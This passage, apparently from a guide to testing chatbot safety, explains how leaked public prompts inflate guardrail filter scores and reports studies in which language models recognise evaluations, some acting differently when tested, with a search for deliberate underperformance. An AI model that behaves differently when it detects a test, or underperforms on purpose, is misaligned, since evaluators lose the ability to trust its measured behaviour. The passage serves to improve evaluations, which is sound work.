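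### Leaked tests and recognised tests

A model may do well on a public suite because its developers trained it on the same or very similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters that classify messages as safe or harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Chance can't explain the drop, because the 95% interval for the new prompts runs from about 27% to 42%. The paper describes the drop as consistent with overfitting to public tests and possibly with leaked test data. The new prompts also disguised their purpose better, so some of the drop may be because they were harder. Repeating the public prompts would not have revealed the drop. One remedy is to keep the tests secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program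 to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. The garden shop can likewise keep some of its prompts from the people who edit the chatbot's instructions.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance using the internal activations of each of the six models studied. That doesn't prove that the models act on the difference. When the UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for deliberate underperformance, it found none, but in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the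 same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It is therefore unclear how much recognising a test changes attack success rates, but extra attempts can't remove the effect if every attempt looks like a test. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on messages from its own logs and sending them through the website its customers use.
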